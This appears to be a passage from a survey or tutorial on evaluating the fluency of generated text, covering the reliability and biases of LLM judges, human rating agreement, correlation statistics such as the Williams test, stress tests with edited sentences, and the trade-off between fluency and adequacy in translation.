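Showing the judge both answers at once helped far more than anything else. The judge still graded each answer separately, so the second answer seems to have served as a point of comparison. The rubric mattered more when there was no second answer. Adding three graded examples to the prompt hardly improved these figures. Model size made surprisingly little difference. Qwen3-4B, which can run on a laptop, came within about two points of GPT-4.1 when both models had the rubric and the two answers.

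None of these figures is high, given that random guessing among three possible results would be right about a third of the time. The judges did even worse at matching the exact grade, as measured by macro-F1, which averages a judge's accuracy over the five grades so that common grades don't dominate. Random guessing would get at most 20%, GPT-4.1 got 32% when grading one answer at a time, and the best result for any judge was 38.5%.

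The researchers used the remaining pairs to train Llama4-Scout by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for matching the human grades. After training, it overtook the commercial models and agreed with the human ratings about as well as the annotators did. But training a judge this way gives up the main convenience of using an LLM, since someone has to collect the ratings first.

### Scores that follow other qualities

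A judge told to ignore content may still let it affect the score. In *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024) sorted the overlapping definitions in earlier research into 11 separate qualities, to rule out vague wording as a cause of confusion. They then designed 18 ways of damaging a text, each aimed at a particular quality, and checked which scores changed. The models often confused the qualities, lowering scores that the damage should not have affected.

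An evaluator can test a model's fluency ratings by making a few dozen pairs of original and edited sentences from their own data and measuring how far the score moves within each pair. For example, changing "close" to "open" in "The city council voted to close the old bridge to cars" should not change the score, but changing "voted" to "vote" should lower it. The test needs no human ratings, because the edit determines how the score should change.

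The usual precaution is to rate each quality with a separate prompt. Xu and colleagues' prompt for judging the intended trait excludes grammar and fluency, and their fluency prompt excludes content. Leaving out the question or the source text, as they also did, gives the judge less to be influenced by. Neither precaution stops the content of the text itself from affecting the score. In their results, Gemma-2-9B averaged 3.72 for fluency without steering and 3.96 when a prompt with three examples steered it towards a broad personality trait. Expressing a personality shouldn't make text more grammatical. The judge may have given higher scores because of the tone, or the short example answers may have led the model to write shorter text with fewer flaws, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

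Some rubrics mix fluency with other qualities. *MENLO*'s fluency rubric also covers coherence, so a judge that follows it will produce scores that depend on the logic of the answer.

### A different wording, a different score

People mostly give the same ratings when their instructions are reworded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether LLM judges do too. They took published judge prompts for several tasks, including one for the coherence, consistency and fluency of the *SummEval* summaries, and had a language model write four paraphrases of each. For example, one paraphrase asked whether a response is "clear and easy to comprehend" instead of "understandable". Human reviewers confirmed that the paraphrases asked for the same task. Five judge models then rated the same texts with all five versions of each prompt.

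The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. When they ran the same prompt five times with almost no sampling randomness, kappa was 0.89. When they changed the wording, it fell to 0.24. A breakdown by judge model gives a higher average of 0.40, which is still poor. For the "understandable" question, the closest to fluency in that breakdown, the average was 0.31, ranging from 0.15 for Kimi-K2.5 to 0.60 for GPT-oss-120B. Ten human annotators working from the same paraphrases reached 0.80.

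Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly every text is good. Suppose two versions of a prompt each mark 5 texts out of 100 as disfluent, but have only one of these texts in common. They agree on 92 texts, yet kappa is only 0.16, because two judges who each answer "fluent" 95% of the time would agree on about 90 by chance. This effect doesn't fully account for the result, because raw agreement was low too, with identical judgments for only 32% of the items on yes/no questions and 14% on the longer scales.

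A newer model didn't solve the problem for summaries. Subasic and colleagues gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 the same prompts. The two models' ratings agreed well on objective tasks such as checking an answer's correctness (a kappa of 0.82), but on summaries the kappa was only 0.25.

An evaluator can't avoid the problem by choosing the wording carefully, because no version was consistently best. Paraphrases closer in meaning didn't produce scores that agreed more. However, the wording may affect comparisons with human ratings less than the kappa values suggest. On three datasets, the original prompt ranked third or fourth of the five, but the best prompt's correlation was at most 0.02 higher. Much of the variation is therefore noise in individual scores, which averaging can reduce. Subasic and colleagues recommend combining the judgments from several wordings. Using all five takes five times as much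 compute as using one, but a selective version got 86% of the gain in stability with about twice the compute.

The same study supports Liu and colleagues' repeated sampling. At a sampling temperature of 0.7, which makes the judge's answers more random, agreement between runs of the same prompt was only 0.39. A single rating at that setting is about as unreliable as a rating from a reworded prompt. A temperature close to zero makes the rating repeatable, but the rating still depends on the prompt's wording, so an evaluator who reports only repeat runs will overestimate the judge's stability.

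### A preference for model-written text

Averaging scores across prompts can't remove an error that all the prompts share. Liu and colleagues found such an error when they had GPT-4 score news summaries written by the freelancers from Zhang and colleagues' study and by a GPT-3.5 model. GPT-4 gave the GPT-3.5 summaries higher scores even for articles where people had preferred the freelancer's. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model may apply the same idea of a good summary when it judges as when it writes. The scores covered several qualities, so they don't show how much of the preference is about fluency.

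Anand and colleagues compared text from base models, which only continue text, with text from post-trained versions, which have been trained further to act as assistants. Claude rated the post-trained text 1.69 points more fluent on average. People also preferred it in a check of 60 comparisons across the types of text studied, but by 0.86 points. The gap in Claude's scores was about twice as large, though 60 comparisons are too few to estimate that ratio precisely.

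*MENLO* improved a small chatbot by training it with rewards from a trained judge. Both people and LLM evaluators found the new version better, but the LLM evaluators put the gain 0.6 points higher than people did. Part of that difference may come from training against a judge, which encourages a model to produce whatever that judge rewards.

A judge is therefore more reliable about which text is more fluent than about how large the difference is. A developer who reports that a change improved fluency by a full point should have people rate at least some of the same texts. Including good human-written text also helps, since a judge that ranks it below every system's output is probably reacting to style. Using a judge from a different developer may weaken the preference, but models from different developers can share the same habits.

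### Languages with less training text

Most evaluators test LLM judges in English, and early attempts in other languages went badly. In *Towards Large Language Model driven Reference-less Translation Evaluation*, Mujadia, Mishra and colleagues (2024) asked LLaMA-2-7B to score 1,000 translations from English into each of five Indian languages on a scale up to 100. In Hindi, 943 of the translations received a score of 90, as did 941 in Tamil and 788 in Gujarati, so the scores were little use for ranking translations.

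Mujadia and colleagues then fine-tuned several models on human ratings of overall translation quality. With LLaMA-2-13B, the Spearman correlations were 0.52 for Gujarati, 0.51 for Marathi and Tamil, 0.40 for Hindi and 0.34 for Telugu. The number of training examples does not explain the differences between languages, since Marathi had 26,000 and the others had 7,000 each. Some of the differences may come from the test sentences, because any judge would have a lower correlation on a language whose translations were all of similar quality.

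Modern judges are much better than LLaMA-2, but an average over many languages can hide the same unevenness. GPT-4.1's best result in *MENLO* was 59% over the 47 varieties. A hypothetical judge that was right 62% of the time in 40 of them and 42% in the other seven would also average 59%, but it would be little better than guessing in those seven.

*MENLO*'s data make this check possible because native speakers rated about the same number of examples in every language variety. A developer working in one language should look at the result for that language first. If it is poor, a dedicated scorer such as Samuel and colleagues' Norwegian model may be better.

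### Fluent text that still sounds like a machine

Grammar checks find few errors in the English of current models. Evaluators have become more interested in naturalness, and in a recognisable style that Anand and colleagues describe as polished phrasing, hedging, affirming phrases and very regular structure.

They measured this style by having base and post-trained models continue the openings of human-written news stories, essays, opinion pieces, fiction and scientific abstracts. They kept only continuations within 20% of the length of the human one, then ran them through AI detectors, which estimate whether a machine wrote a text. The strongest detector, Pangram, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained continuations but only 9.2% of the base ones. GPTZero flagged 84.5% and 2.9%, respectively.

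Yet in the pairwise comparison, the judge preferred the post-trained text for fluency, with a win rate of 0.94. The text that reads better is also much easier to identify as machine-written. This is a problem for a rubric like that of Xu and colleagues, which describes flawless text as "indistinguishable from high-quality human writing". A polished answer may be free of errors but still easy to identify as machine-written, so a judge that gives it a 4 has ignored that part of the definition.

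Anand and colleagues also measured how much wording each continuation shared with a large collection of text from before 2023. For each word, they found the longest sequence of words starting there that also appears in the collection, then averaged the lengths. In all five genres, the average was highest for human text, lower for base models and lowest for post-trained models. So the post-trained models got better fluency ratings than the base models despite sharing less wording with human text, whereas overlap metrics give higher scores to text that shares more.

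One objection is that the base models continued the text, while the post-trained models got an instruction in their chat format. When the researchers gave three pairs of models the same plain prompt, the gap in detection remained, at 31, 51 and 90 percentage points, though the post-trained models wrote worse under those conditions. Another objection is that a detector can respond to statistical patterns that nobody notices, and a person may find a single polished paragraph natural and recognise the style only after reading dozens. Detection rates are therefore not fluency scores. An evaluator who cares about this style should ask about it separately, with human text for comparison, and not expect a general fluency rating to include it.

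### Where fluency still breaks

Grammar remains a live concern when someone interferes with how a model produces text. Even raising the sampling temperature, which gives unlikely tokens a better chance, can do it. Dao and colleagues generated solutions to school mathematics problems at four temperatures:

| Temperature | Fluency (1–100) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.3 | 89.4% |
| 1.16 | 97.0 | 88.5% |
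| 1.26 | 96.4 | 88.3% |
| 1.50 | 37.4 | 59.8% |

The text hardly changes up to 1.26 and then gets much worse. A developer who tested only the first three settings would have no warning of the decline at the last one.

They were mainly studying a way to keep competitors from training models on a system's written reasoning. An earlier method, antidistillation sampling, does this by altering the probabilities of the next token while the system writes. In one solution produced with that method, the system adds up the thickness of four books correctly, but repeats its working several times and fills line after line with "Pistons" before giving the right answer. Checking only the answer would miss this. At about 80% accuracy, the older method's solutions averaged 64.5 for fluency, compared with 87.5 for the new method, although both figures varied by more than 7 points between training runs. A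 judge is well suited to this task because the faults are obvious and the scale was designed to catch them.

Changing the model's internals can have similar effects. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers. In *Test-Time Latent Computation to Improve Visual Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) made models that describe images run some of their layers twice. For each range of repeated layers, GPT-5.1 checked the descriptions of 500 images, and a single repetitive or garbled description ruled the range out. In a model with 36 layers, repeating any range between layers 8 and 35 was safe, while ranges that started earlier could produce broken text.

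That strict criterion works only if the judge almost never raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged one good description in 500, it would rule out about 63% of the harmless ranges. The 406 possible ranges between layers 8 and 35 gave about 203,000 descriptions without a reported failure, so false alarms on this kind of text must be very rare. The result doesn't show how many slightly awkward descriptions the judge let through.

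New types of model can also produce repetitive text that gets a low perplexity. *ELF* (Hu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a diffusion language model, which normally refines its text over many steps, to use fewer. When one intermediate version had to write in a single step, it produced repetitive text with a perplexity of 1.7, far lower than good text would have. The researchers marked such results as degenerate because the unigram entropy was also very low. A language model asked to rate the text would probably notice the repetition at once, as would a person.

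## Choosing a fluency score and checking it against people

Almost every kind of fluency score has correlated well with human ratings on some texts and poorly on others. A published correlation is therefore a poor guide to a new task, and evaluators need to test candidate scores against human ratings of their own texts.

### Collecting texts and ratings

The first step is to gather outputs from several systems. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) recommends a mix of baselines and strong systems that work in different ways, plus weakened versions of one system, such as the same model trained on less data. It sets the minimum for a system-level correlation at five systems. With five, Pearson's r has to exceed 0.88 to differ significantly from zero, so the sentence-level correlation matters too. Good human-written texts also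 belong in the sample for comparison.

The evaluator then defines fluency and writes a rating scale, both of which should suit the texts. Some of Markle and colleagues' sentences were transcribed speech, so they told raters not to penalize the ellipses and dashes that marked pauses. It also helps to ask raters to correct what they object to, as Ma and Miyao (2026) did in *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* when three native speakers checked their test sentences for grammar, fluency and adequacy.

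WMT, the yearly translation competition, uses a pilot to decide how many ratings each text needs. Raters score translations on a continuous scale up to 100, and the organizers subtract each rater's average from their scores to remove differences in strictness. For the pilot, they collect 100 ratings for each of a few translations. They average the first few ratings of each translation and correlate the result with the average of the rest. They find the smallest number of first ratings that gives a high enough correlation, then collect that many for every other translation.

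The number of rated texts also matters. A correlation of 0.45 has a 95% confidence interval of 0.26 to 0.61 with 80 texts, and 0.38 to 0.52 with 500. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines LLM judges and existing metrics into a single score for a new task, using fewer than 100 human ratings. That many ratings may be enough to build a score, but not to show which of two similar scores is better.

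Fluency ratings may differ between groups of raters. In *ReproHum #0033-3*, Li, Lai and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier study in which people rated the fluency of scientific definitions written by three models. The relative results were comparable, but the absolute scores were lower. A threshold borrowed from a published study, such as "accept anything rated 3.5 or more", would therefore accept fewer texts if the new raters were stricter. Correlations are less affected, because subtracting the same amount from every rating leaves Pearson's r unchanged.

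### Rater agreement and the highest possible correlation

Ratings contain noise, so even a perfect metric can't correlate with them at 1. Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of scores that comes from real differences between the texts. If the ratings have reliability ρ_h and the metric has reliability ρ_m, the attenuation formula gives the correlation an evaluator will observe:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_h\,\rho_m}$$

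ρ_m is 1 for a metric that always gives the same text the same score, but lower for an LLM judge because its ratings vary between runs.

If two raters make independent errors of the same size, the correlation between them equals the reliability of a single rating. Markle and colleagues report average correlations between raters of 0.72 for English fluency and 0.55 for Chinese. A perfect metric would therefore correlate with one rater at √0.72, or 0.85, in English and √0.55, or 0.74, in Chinese. Averaging k raters raises the reliability to

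$$\rho_k=\frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

With three raters, this is 0.89 for English and 0.79 for Chinese, and the highest possible correlations rise to 0.94 and 0.89.

An evaluator can also use the formula to correct a correlation for noise in the ratings. A metric that correlates at 0.50 with the average of three Chinese raters would correlate at about 0.56 with noise-free ratings. The correction is small because the raters agree well, so noise explains little of a low correlation. The correction assumes that raters' errors are independent. If all the raters mark down long sentences, they will agree with one another, and a metric that favours short sentences will look better than it is.

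Agreement between raters also depends on how much the texts differ in fluency. In the English ratings, average scores ranged widely, from 1.44 out of 4 for the weakest system to 3.35 for the human-written references. If the same raters scored texts with half that spread in true fluency and made errors of the same size, the correlation between raters would fall from 0.72 to about 0.39.

### When all the texts are good

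The same restricted range lowers the correlation between a metric and people. Suppose a metric's score is a text's true fluency plus random noise. If σ is the standard deviation of true fluency across the texts and τ is the standard deviation of the noise, the correlation between the metric and true fluency is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}$$

The table applies this to one metric, with τ = 0.6, on two sets of texts. The third row assumes that fluency and noise are normally distributed.

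| | Weak and strong systems | Strong systems only |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of true fluency (σ) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Correlation with true fluency | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Chance of ranking two random texts correctly | 80% | 60% |
| Mean squared error | 0.230 | 0.036 |
| Mean squared error of giving every text the average rating | 0.640 | 0.040 |

The metric is equally precise in both columns. An evaluator who saw only the first column would trust it and one who saw only the second might discard it, but both would be judging the mix of texts as much as the metric. The correlation of 0.80 is also no evidence that the metric can choose between two strong systems. It ranks a pair of their texts correctly only 60% of the time.

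Averaging over many texts can make that comparison reliable. Suppose one strong system is 0.1 points more fluent than another and the metric scores 500 texts from each. The standard error of the difference between their average scores is √(2 × (0.36 + 0.04)/500), or 0.04, so the metric will usually detect the 0.1-point gap. With 50 texts from each, the standard error is 0.13, which is larger than the gap. However, averaging won't remove an LLM judge's preference for one system's style.

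Kann and colleagues added mean squared error to their evaluation because of restricted range. If all the outputs are equally good, Pearson's r is either undefined or close to 0, however precise the metric is. To compute the error, they find the straight line that best converts the metric's scores into ratings and average the squared differences between the converted scores and the ratings. The result is in the units of the rating scale, squared, and it equals

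$$\text{MSE}=(1-r^2)\,\text{Var}(h)$$

where Var(h) is the variance of the human ratings. A low error can therefore mean that the metric is good or that the ratings hardly vary. WordSLOR had an error of 0.161 on the compressions by Seq2seq and 0.307 on those by ILP, although its correlation was higher for ILP. But the variance of the Seq2seq ratings was only 0.17, so giving every text the average rating would have done almost as well as WordSLOR. Mean squared error is useful only next to that baseline.

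Adding bad texts to the sample raises a metric's correlation with human ratings, but it doesn't make the metric better at comparing strong systems. The correlation for the strong systems alone is more informative, as is the share of pairs in which the text people preferred gets the higher score.

### Testing the difference between two metrics

Suppose metric A correlates with the ratings of 500 texts at 0.45 and metric B at 0.40. Standard software will report that both correlations differ significantly from zero, but the evaluator wants to know whether A is better than B. The two correlations share the same texts and the same ratings, so an unusual rating affects both. The Williams test, which WMT uses to compare metrics, takes this into account. With r_ah and r_bh as the correlations of the two metrics with the human ratings, r_ab as their correlation with each other, and n texts:

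$$t=(r_{ah}-r_{bh})\sqrt{\frac{(n-1)(1+r_{ab})}{2K\,\frac{n-1}{n-3}+\frac{(r_{ah}+r_{bh})^2}{4}(1-r_{ab})^3}}$$

$$K=1-r_{ah}^2-r_{bh}^2-r_{ab}^2+2\,r_{ah}\,r_{bh}\,r_{ab}$$

With hundreds of texts, a difference is significant at the 5% level if t is above 1.96 or below −1.96. If A and B correlate with each other at 0.9, as two versions of SLOR might, t is 2.79 and A's lead is significant. If they correlate at only 0.3, as SLOR and an overlap metric might, t is 1.08 and the same lead could easily be due to chance. When two metrics score texts similarly, the particular sample of texts affects both results in much the same way, so a gap between them is more likely to be real.

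Kann and colleagues used a test based on Fisher's transformation instead. The usual form of that test assumes the two correlations come from different texts. In this example it gives a p-value of about 0.34 no matter how similar the metrics are, so it would miss the first result.

A test often leaves several metrics tied. In WMT's 2017 evaluation of Chinese-to-English translation, no metric significantly outperformed any of the top nine, so all nine were joint winners. The evaluator can then choose the one that is cheapest to run. Both tests also assume that the texts are independent, which isn't true if five systems each responded to the same 100 inputs. Resampling whole inputs, with all five outputs for each, avoids that problem.

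*Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* found that the share of text-generation papers using statistical inference fell from 32.6% in 2022 to 28.0% in 2024.

### Stress tests

A fluency score can correlate well with human ratings and still miss a specific type of error, particularly if few of the rated texts contain it. An evaluator can look for such weaknesses by editing good sentences in ways that have a known effect on fluency. The table shows four edits of "The city council voted to close the old bridge to cars", with the ROUGE-L score of each against the original sentence.

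| Edit | Result | ROUGE-L | What a fluency score should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled words | The city council old to bridge the close voted to cars | 0.64 | Fall sharply |
| Dropped function words | City council voted close old bridge cars | 0.78 | Fall |
| Repetition | The city council voted to close voted to close the old bridge to cars | 0.88 | Fall |
| Fluent paraphrase | Drivers will lose the old bridge after a council vote | 0.29 | Stay about the same |

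ROUGE-L gives its lowest score to the paraphrase, the only fluent sentence of the four.

Probability scores should detect shuffled words well, but dropped function words are harder to detect. Dropping them makes the remaining words less predictable, which lowers SLOR. But function words usually gain little probability from context, so removing them also raises the average gain per word, which raises SLOR. It is worth testing which effect is larger. Repetition is the main danger, because it can lower perplexity and so make the text look more fluent.

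A trained scorer should react to the kinds of damage in its training data. UniEval was trained on shuffled, shortened and repetitive text, so passing these tests would be little evidence of how well it scores an awkward but complete sentence. The evaluator should test such a scorer on other errors too, such as wrong prepositions. An LLM judge should catch all three kinds of damage. The paraphrase is a harder test for a judge, since it may give a higher score to a version that another language model wrote.

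Ryan and colleagues measure both kinds of response. Sensitivity is the share of texts whose score falls after a damaging edit. Stability measures how little the scores move after a harmless one. With N texts and scores scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Sensitivity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[s^{(i)}_{\text{worse}}<s^{(i)}_{\text{orig}}\big],\qquad \text{Stability}=1-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big|s^{(i)}_{\text{orig}}-s^{(i)}_{\text{same}}\big|$$

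Both figures are necessary. In the example above, ROUGE-L has a perfect sensitivity of 1, since all three damaged sentences score below the original, but its stability is only 0.29. A metric that gave every text the same score would have a stability of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. Random scores between 0 and 1 would have a sensitivity of 0.5 and a stability of 0.67, so a stability of 0.7 is barely better than chance.

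Artificial edits may differ from the errors that real systems make, so the evaluator should also read the texts on which the metric and the raters disagree most. Wei sorted translations into three equal groups by human rating, then looked for high BLEU scores in the worst group and low ones in the best. One bad translation contained "opening ceremony" three times and had a sentence-level BLEU score of 0.48. Another, an untranslated Chinese name followed by "wrote", scored 0.71 because it was so short. A good translation about two factories closing scored 0.07. Wei found even five or ten such examples instructive.

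### Reporting adequacy beside fluency

Neither a fluency score nor fluent wording shows that a text is wrong. Martindale and Carpuat (2018), in *Fluency Over Adequacy*, showed 89 people in the US a series of five machine translations of news. Participants rated their trust in the system after reading each one, then saw a human translation and could revise the rating. Everyone saw the same good translations except for the fourth, which was disfluent for one group and fluent but wrong in meaning for another. Average trust fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent translation. It fell by only 0.21 after the misleading one, which was not a significant change compared with the group that saw another good translation.

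This was a pilot study with only one example of each error. Martindale and Carpuat also didn't check whether participants understood the human translation, so some may not have realized they had been misled. Misleading translations were rare, making up about 1% of outputs in the 2016 WMT competition, but readers who don't know the source language have little chance of spotting them.

In a larger study, *Toward Machine Translation Literacy*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the error has consequences. They asked 452 visitors to a language museum to help a fictional Spanish speaker find a lost item. Visitors read a Spanish message with its English translation, chose which of two pictures matched the message, and learned whether they were right. In one message, the writer had stepped on letters and signs in many languages, but the translation read "Write letters and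 signs of many languages." The correct picture showed a floor covered in characters, and the wrong one showed a wall of handwritten notes.

Visitors with little or no Spanish chose the wrong picture more often after translations like this. Those with no Spanish didn't notice the fluency errors, though English speakers had detected them in an earlier check. Visitors who had seen fluency errors were less willing to use the translator again (2.81 out of 5) than those who had seen harmless errors of meaning (3.00). Visitors misled by an error of meaning were in between, at 2.90. The differences are small, but they suggest that people trust a system somewhat less once they discover that a translation was wrong, which they often can't do outside an experiment.

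Evaluators sometimes argue that a separate fluency score is unnecessary. Wei recommends asking raters a single question about quality, and WMT stopped rating fluency separately partly because fluency scores correlated so closely with adequacy scores. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, explain why that correlation is misleading. Suppose an easy sentence has two translations, one scoring 4.8 for accuracy and 4.6 for fluency, and the other 4.6 for accuracy and 4.8 for fluency. A hard sentence also has two, one scoring 2.8 for accuracy and 2.6 for fluency, and the other 2.6 for accuracy and 2.8 for fluency. Across all four translations, accuracy and fluency correlate at 0.98, because the easy sentence's translations score higher on both. But for each sentence, the more accurate translation is the less fluent one.

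Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, argue that such a trade-off is almost unavoidable. Translating the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" as "My teacher is nice" sounds natural but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. They define a system's naturalness by how closely its output as a whole resembles text originally written in the target language. By this definition, a system that ignored its input and printed random English sentences from a newspaper would be perfectly natural but useless for translation. They define A(N) as the best accuracy that any system can achieve with a naturalness of at least N. Raising N leaves fewer systems to choose from, so it cannot increase A(N). If a system at this limit becomes more natural, its accuracy will fall or at best stay the same.

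Flamich and colleagues say that many translations are still both accurate and fluent, and their theory gives no estimate of how large the trade-off is. Their human ratings come from the 2024 WMT competition. Among weaker systems, adequacy and fluency ratings rose together, while among the strongest, a higher score on one tended to go with a lower score on the other. This trade-off was clearest for English–German and Japanese–Chinese. Unbabel's system, which its developers optimized for the trained metric COMET, led on automatic metrics and had strong adequacy ratings, but its fluency was lower and human judges preferred other systems.

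Averaging fluency and adequacy ratings hides the difference between them. A text with 5 for fluency and 1 for adequacy would get the same average as one with 3 for both, although the first might read well but be false. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* proposes keeping every system that no other system beats systematically across the measured qualities, without deciding how much each quality counts. The simplest way to apply the idea is to publish both scores for each system and let readers decide which matters more for a legal document or a novel.

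### Matching the score to the situation

A filter that rejects disfluent outputs at run time has no references to compare them with, so it can't use overlap metrics. When disfluent outputs are rare, many of the texts it rejects may be fluent. For example, if 5% of a system's outputs are disfluent, and a filter catches 80% of them but also rejects 10% of the fluent ones, only about 30% of the texts it rejects will be disfluent. The evaluator should therefore set the cut-off using rated outputs from the same system, with fluent and disfluent texts in the same proportions as in real use.

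Fluency scores need the most caution in less-resourced languages. Markle and colleagues trained a model to write in four indigenous languages of the Americas and scored its output against references with BERTScore. The scores were 0.80 for Navajo, 0.78 for Arápaho, 0.82 for Sanapaná and 0.67 for Kukama, compared with 0.83 for their best English model. But speakers of Navajo and Arápaho told them that the model imitated the look of the languages fairly well while its output was nonsensical and ungrammatical. Having a few speakers read a page of output before calculating any correlation can keep researchers from trusting misleading scores like these.

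| Situation | Suitable score | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering outputs at run time | SLOR or a trained scorer, with a separate check for repetition | How many good texts the cut-off rejects |
| Comparing strong systems | An LLM judge that compares two outputs for the same input, in both orders | Whether people agree on a sample of the pairs, and whether the judge favours one system's style |
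| Less-resourced languages | Ratings from native speakers first, then SLOR from a model trained on that language, or a scorer trained on damaged text | Whether the score separates good text from nonsense in that language |
| References already at hand | ROUGE-LM, which adds SLOR to ROUGE-L, with a separate score for adequacy | Whether the references are fluent, and whether fluent paraphrases lose points |
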